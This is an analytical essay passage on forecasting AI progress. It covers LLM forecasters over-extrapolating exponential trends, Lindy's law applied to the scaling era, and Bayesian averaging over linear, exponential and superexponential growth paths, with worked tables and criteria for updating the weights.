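Suppose a case count stands at 100 and doubles at every step. A capable model extrapolates the trend and sets its 90th percentile for five steps ahead at 3,200, while a weaker model sets it at 400. If growth breaks and the count falls to 50, the capable model's penalty is 315 and the weaker model's is 35. Had the count been rising by 10 at each step, extrapolating the trend would have given an estimate of 150 and a penalty of only 10. A wrong extrapolation therefore brings a much larger penalty when the trend is exponential than when it is linear, at least if errors are measured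 in cases rather than doublings.

By the same arithmetic, if growth continues to 3,200, the capable model has no penalty and the weaker one has a penalty of 2,520. The capable model's higher estimate has the lower average penalty unless the chance of a break is above 90%. The capable models did worse because growth broke in every simulated epidemic, as it does sooner or later in real ones. They recognised the curve correctly but misjudged how often such curves end. Nobody knows that frequency for AI progress, so the result is a warning about overconfidence but isn't evidence that a break is coming.

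Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, all chosen because a break had occurred. A fairer test used 1,339 local measles seasons in the United States between 1928 and 1962, without selecting the dramatic ones. More capable models forecast better than less capable ones two weeks ahead, but worse at 16 to 20 weeks. This reversal did not appear for influenza, whose outbreaks overshoot much less.

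Telling the models what the numbers represented improved some forecasts. Given the country and date, more capable models forecast COVID-19 better than weaker ones, but the information made no difference for hyperinflation. One Claude Opus 4.6 forecast for Brazil included the possibility that a currency reform could stop the inflation, but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

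Ordinary forecasting benchmarks can miss this failure entirely, because many include only questions about whether a value will pass some threshold. A model that answers "yes, with 80% probability" gets the same score whether it predicts a small overshoot or an absurd one. In the experiments based on a strategy game, the more capable models made worse numerical forecasts but did better on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds. The strongest model tested had an ECI of 155, below the leading models of 2026, so newer ones may have improved. Until newer models are tested, a bot's good record on yes-or-no questions is no reason to trust its forecast of the 2030 time horizon.

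### How far to trust the 39%

Pooled forecasts generally deserve some trust. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Collective forecasts mostly matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Researchers could measure calibration because they had so many questions. The state of AI in 2030 will be a single outcome, which is too few to measure calibration, and no group has a record of forecasting changes from exponential to linear growth.

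The 39% chance given to AI matching the slow scenario in 2030 is probably too high for software. Respondents began answering before the rapid gains of early 2026, the scenario's software threshold is close to what models could already do in February, and similar groups have recently underestimated progress. These reasons apply less strongly to robots. They also don't show how likely growth is to slow after 2026, because a forecaster who simply assumed that every fast trend would continue would have seemed accurate throughout the period that Todd examined.

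A better survey would ask each person to forecast the 50% time horizon at the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030, instead of using labels such as "slow". The gains between those dates would show whether that person expects exponential growth, linear growth or something in between. Researchers could score the first forecast within about a year, rather than waiting until 2030 for a panel to interpret the labels.

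## How much probability should a slowdown get?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out in a review of the field that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Forecasters therefore need another way to estimate the probability of a slowdown. They could use the economists' 39% for slow progress, but a survey average comes without reasons they could check. They could also work from the age of the trend, the forces behind it, or how well competing curves predict new data. For AI, these methods give quite different answers.

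### Every exponential ends

People who expect a slowdown often argue that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve. They are right about the long run. If training compute quadrupled every year for another forty years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^24, and nobody could build or power enough chips to supply it.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that this argument makes a slowdown certain eventually, but replies that it doesn't raise the odds of one in any particular year. The argument was just as true in 2020, and anyone who acted on it then would have missed six years of rapid growth.

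Alexander asks sceptics to choose between a model and a default. A model would need figures for the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and some account of where other people's models went wrong. Sceptics who would rather treat AI as a black box should use Lindy's law. (The same choice faces anyone who is sure that growth will continue.)

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law takes its name from a New York delicatessen. It predicts how long something will last when the forecaster knows nothing about it except its age. If a trend has lasted t₀ years, the chance that it breaks within the next s years is

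s/(t₀ + s)

Alexander illustrates the formula with a geyser and a sign saying when it last erupted. If that was ten minutes ago, the formula gives a 60/70, or 86%, chance of another eruption within the next hour. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

He dates AI's scaling era from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote in 2026. The chance of a break within two more years is then 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% at seven years, which is the median forecast. A quarter of the probability falls within the first two years and four months, and another quarter lies more than 21 years away.

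Alexander describes Lindy's law as the rule that a process will continue "on average" for about as long as it already has. That is true of the median but not of the mean, which is infinite. The chance of survival shrinks so slowly that it is still 10% after 63 years. Any finite expected duration therefore depends mostly on the choice of cutoff. If we count only the years before a cutoff of S years, the mean is t₀ · ln(1 + S/t₀), which is 19 years for a cutoff of a century and 35 years for a cutoff of a millennium.

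The law sounds as if old trends were tougher than young ones, but Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that they needn't be. Suppose a trend has the same risk k of breaking every year. Nobody knows k, and at the outset all values between zero and some maximum K are equally plausible. Averaged over those values, the chance of lasting t years is

(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

which soon becomes practically 1/(Kt). A trend that has already lasted t₀ years then has a chance of t₀/(t₀ + s) of lasting s more, which is Lindy's law. Each year without a break is evidence against the high values of k, so the forecaster's estimate of the risk falls while the risk itself stays the same.

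Laplace worked out a version for separate trials in 1814. If each year counts as a trial, then by his formula a trend that has lasted n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of breaking in the next one. After seven years, the chance of a break is 11% in the next year and 20% in the next two, close to Lindy's 22%.

### What the age of a trend leaves out

The formula is only as good as the start date, and AI offers several.

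| Start of the clock | Age in December 2026 | Chance of a break by December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The transformer, the design behind language models, 2017 | 9.5 years | 17% |
| The scaling era, 2019 | 7.8 years | 20% |
| The faster trend in the ECI, autumn 2024 | 2.3 years | 47% |
| The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, February 2026 | 0.8 years | 71% |

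Alexander's wording favours one of the later dates. He says the median wait for a trend to change shape should equal the time since it last changed, and AI's trend last changed in 2024, or possibly 2026. His 22% should then be closer to 50%. But a trend can change by speeding up or slowing down, and both of these recent changes were accelerations. If half of all breaks are slowdowns, a 47% chance of a break becomes a 23% chance of a slowdown, which is close to his original 22%, though for a different reason. That 23% covers plateaus and slower exponentials as well as straight lines.

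The law gives yet another answer if we apply it to discoveries. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander notes that the transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for another idea of that size is nine years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. He uses this to argue that people who think AI needs a new paradigm should still worry.

The same calculation can also count against the trend. Reasoning training is a little over two years old, so the chance that no advance of similar size arrives in the next two years is about 53%. If the exponential needs a steady supply of such advances, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argues, Lindy's law puts the chance of a slowdown well above 22%. Alexander expects discoveries to come faster than the law suggests because the field has many more researchers than it used to. That may well be right, but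 a forecaster who relies on it is using knowledge about AI and no longer treating it as a black box.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) criticizes the same formula, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had derived from the idea that nobody observes a thing at a special moment in its life. The physicist Carlton Caves would say that a forecast should use what is known about how the thing works from the start. Gott's predictions had a good record. Of 44 plays running in New York on one day in 1993, 42 had closed by 2016, all within his 95% range.

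In 1999 Caves responded by collecting the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picking the six over ten years old. For each one he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. The formula gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age, so Gott could expect to win $3,000. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

The examples of the plays and the dogs are compatible. In a mixed group, the guess that each thing will last as long again as it already has is too high as often as it is too low, and Ord shows that this holds for any pattern of lifespans. For a particular twelve-year-old dog, the guess is almost certainly too high, because people know roughly how long dogs live. Caves concludes that the formula suits only things with no identifiable time scale. *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Kierland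 and Monton, 2005) defends a weaker claim that Caves's argument doesn't refute, that in many circumstances an older process is likely to have more time left.

Lindy's law is a reasonable first guess for the next two years but a poor one for the next twenty. AI does have identifiable time scales, such as the forecast slowdown in spending between 2027 and 2029. Ord's derivation also assumes that the yearly risk of the trend ending could be as low as zero, but the risk can't stay that low for long when the trend relies on exponentially growing compute. Even the median of seven more years would require about 16,000 times today's compute if the fourfold yearly growth continued.

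### The forces behind the trend

A forecaster who opens the box has to weigh dated limits on inputs against the strength of the loop in which AI improves AI. Much depends on which takes effect first. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. On their dates, a new source of growth arrives before a shortage of money slows the old one. Naam thinks the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, in which case little would be there to take over. (He is no advocate of the straight line, though, and expects progress that is "incredibly rapid" next to almost any other technology.)

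Hypothetical numbers show where the two sides disagree. Suppose both give a 60% chance that compute growth falls to half its present pace before 2030. If an optimist about the loop thinks AI research has a 75% chance of making up the loss, the probability of a slowdown is 60% × 25%, or 15%. If a sceptic puts that chance at only 25%, the probability is 60% × 75%, or 45%. Their estimates differ by a factor of three even though they agree about compute, so good evidence about the loop is more useful than another forecast of chip sales.

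Both results are somewhat too low as probabilities of a slowdown, because progress could also slow for other reasons, for instance if OpenAI has worked through its backlog of pretraining ideas. They are much too high as probabilities of linear growth, which would also require compute to stop growing exponentially and AI's help with research to level off.

Unlike Lindy's law, this method gives reasons that other people can check. But every step needs a guess, and people tend to guess in the direction they already lean. Todd found that most forecasters expected too little from AI, which is a reason not to raise the odds of a slowdown on instinct, though the finding comes from a period of acceleration.

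### Averaging over the curves

Bayesian model averaging starts by giving each candidate curve a prior weight. When new data arrive, the forecaster multiplies each weight by how probable the data were under that curve, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The forecast is the weighted average of all the curves' predictions, so even a curve with a low weight affects it slightly.

This example compares three paths for the time horizon, all starting in December 2026 with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The exponential path keeps that doubling time, the linear path keeps growing by the same amount per month as at the start, and on the superexponential path each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The prior weights are round numbers chosen for the example.

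| Path | Prior weight | Rise after one year | Rise after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25% | 3.3-fold | 5.6-fold |
| Exponential | 50% | 10-fold | 102-fold |
| Superexponential | 25% | 14-fold | 1,377-fold |

The median forecast for two years ahead is a 102-fold rise. The mean is 396-fold, though none of the paths leads to a rise near that size. The superexponential path has a quarter of the weight but accounts for 87% of the mean. If each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, that path would reach infinity at exactly 24 months. The mean would then be infinite even if the path had a weight of 1%, while the median would still be 102-fold. Averaging the number of doublings is much safer and gives 6.6 doublings, or a 95-fold rise.

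Suppose that by December 2027 the leading model's horizon, measured on unchanged tasks, has risen fivefold. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of the horizon, each path's fit is e^(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations between the path's prediction and the measured value.

| Path | Distance z | Fit | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
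| Linear | 0.8 | 0.71 | 25% | 45% |
| Exponential | 1.4 | 0.37 | 50% | 48% |
| Superexponential | 2.1 | 0.11 | 25% | 7% |

The reading fits the line almost twice as well as the exponential. But the exponential started with twice the weight, so it still has slightly more. The median forecast for December 2028 is still 102-fold. The mean has dropped to 145-fold, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from a path with only 7% of the weight now.

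Forecasters with other priors would read the same result differently.

| Prior weights (linear, exponential, superexponential) | Weights after the reading | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 45%, 48%, 7% | 102 | 145 |
| One third each | 60%, 31%, 9% | 5.6 | 158 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 69%, 29%, 2% | 5.6 | 62 |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 26%, 55%, 19% | 102 | 325 |

Equal priors are not neutral here. They make the line the most probable path after the reading, with a median of 5.6, but they produce a higher mean than the original priors because they give the fastest path more initial weight. The median is also flawed because it jumps from 102 to 5.6 when the line's weight passes 50%, so a forecaster should publish the weights along with any single number.

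A high reading would be more decisive about linear growth. If the horizon had risen 20-fold, updating the original priors would give linear growth a probability of 0.1%, exponential growth 49% and superexponential growth 51%. One year of data can practically rule out linear growth, but it can hardly separate exponential from superexponential growth, which predict rises of 10-fold and 14-fold. A year later their predictions differ by a factor of more than 13, so the mean forecast depends mostly on how likely each of them is, which early data can't settle.

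In November, METR's assessment implied a speed-up to which even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% probability. This was a single noisy reading, but one of their methods keeps only the model runs that match it, which treats it as exact. Suppose instead that AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in 4% of the runs and 1.2-fold in the rest, and that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a 90% interval. The reading is then about 2.6 times as probable in the fast runs, and their weight rises from 4% to 10%.

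To give a slowdown a much higher probability on this evidence, a forecaster has to believe that the model was wrong to begin with. Lifland and colleagues suspect it was, and list several possible faults. They also added a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, and the forecast dates moved later, which shows that the earlier dates had depended heavily on one reading.

### When none of the curves is right

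The averaging rule assumes that one of the candidates is true. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months from December 2026, as they did before 2024, none of the three paths would be correct. After a year the horizon would have risen 3.3-fold, which happens to match the line's prediction exactly, and the line's weight would rise from 25% to 85%. After two years the horizon would have risen 10.8-fold. The line's prediction would then be too low by almost half, but the old exponential would be off by a factor of nine, so a second reading would raise the line's weight above 99.9% and leave the forecaster almost certain of linear growth even though progress was exponential.

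Adding the missing candidate, a seven-month exponential, helps most. If it and the line share the original 25% equally, each has 42% after the first reading, and the exponential leads by about 70% to 30% after the second. The forecaster would then know that progress had slowed and would be properly unsure whether it was now linear or exponential.

Nobody can list every candidate, but economists have a partial remedy. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide developed a way of combining models whose weights can change over time. They explain in Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that no model is right and that one that worked well in some periods may not in others. They also warn that standard averaging can favor one model too strongly, which is why Jones and colleagues divided the difference in log scores by four when they compared productivity models. Noisy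 data can easily put one model three points ahead in log score, which the standard rule treats as odds of 20 to 1. Dividing by four lowers the odds to about 2 to 1.

The drawback is slow learning. In their simulations, a model that gains about one point a year takes around twenty years to go from a weight of 10% to near certainty. The same division applied to the fivefold reading above would leave the weights at 30%, 51% and 19%, hardly different from the priors. That seems too cautious for a single reading whose noise the calculation already includes. Some such discount is sensible for a run of readings on the same tasks, because they share many of their errors. But it would only delay the mistake in the seven-month example, because discounting doesn't add the missing curve.

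### What should change the weights

A forecaster should write down in advance which results would favor which scenario. In the time horizon example, a rise of less than about sixfold in the first year would favor linear growth, a rise between about sixfold and twelvefold would favor exponential growth, and a larger rise would favor superexponential growth.

- If METR's leading horizon rises less than sixfold between December 2026 and December 2027 on unchanged tasks, weight should move towards a slowdown. A 3.3-fold rise would multiply the odds of the line against the present exponential by 12, a fivefold rise only by 1.9.
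- If it then gains no more hours in 2028 than in 2027, weight should move from a slower exponential to the line. If it gains clearly more, weight should move the other way.
- The same dividing line of sixfold applies to OpenAI's horizon on its own research work between June 2026 and June 2027.
- If METR's horizon rises more than twelvefold in the first year, weight should move towards superexponential growth, but not by much, because the two faster paths are still close together.
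- If the best ECI score from any company bends upwards a second time, the superexponential path should gain more.
- If growth in compute slows and AI progress slows by as much, weight should move away from the superexponential path. If progress keeps its pace, the line should lose most of its weight.
- One disappointing model, or a flattening share of companies that use AI, should leave the weights roughly where they were.
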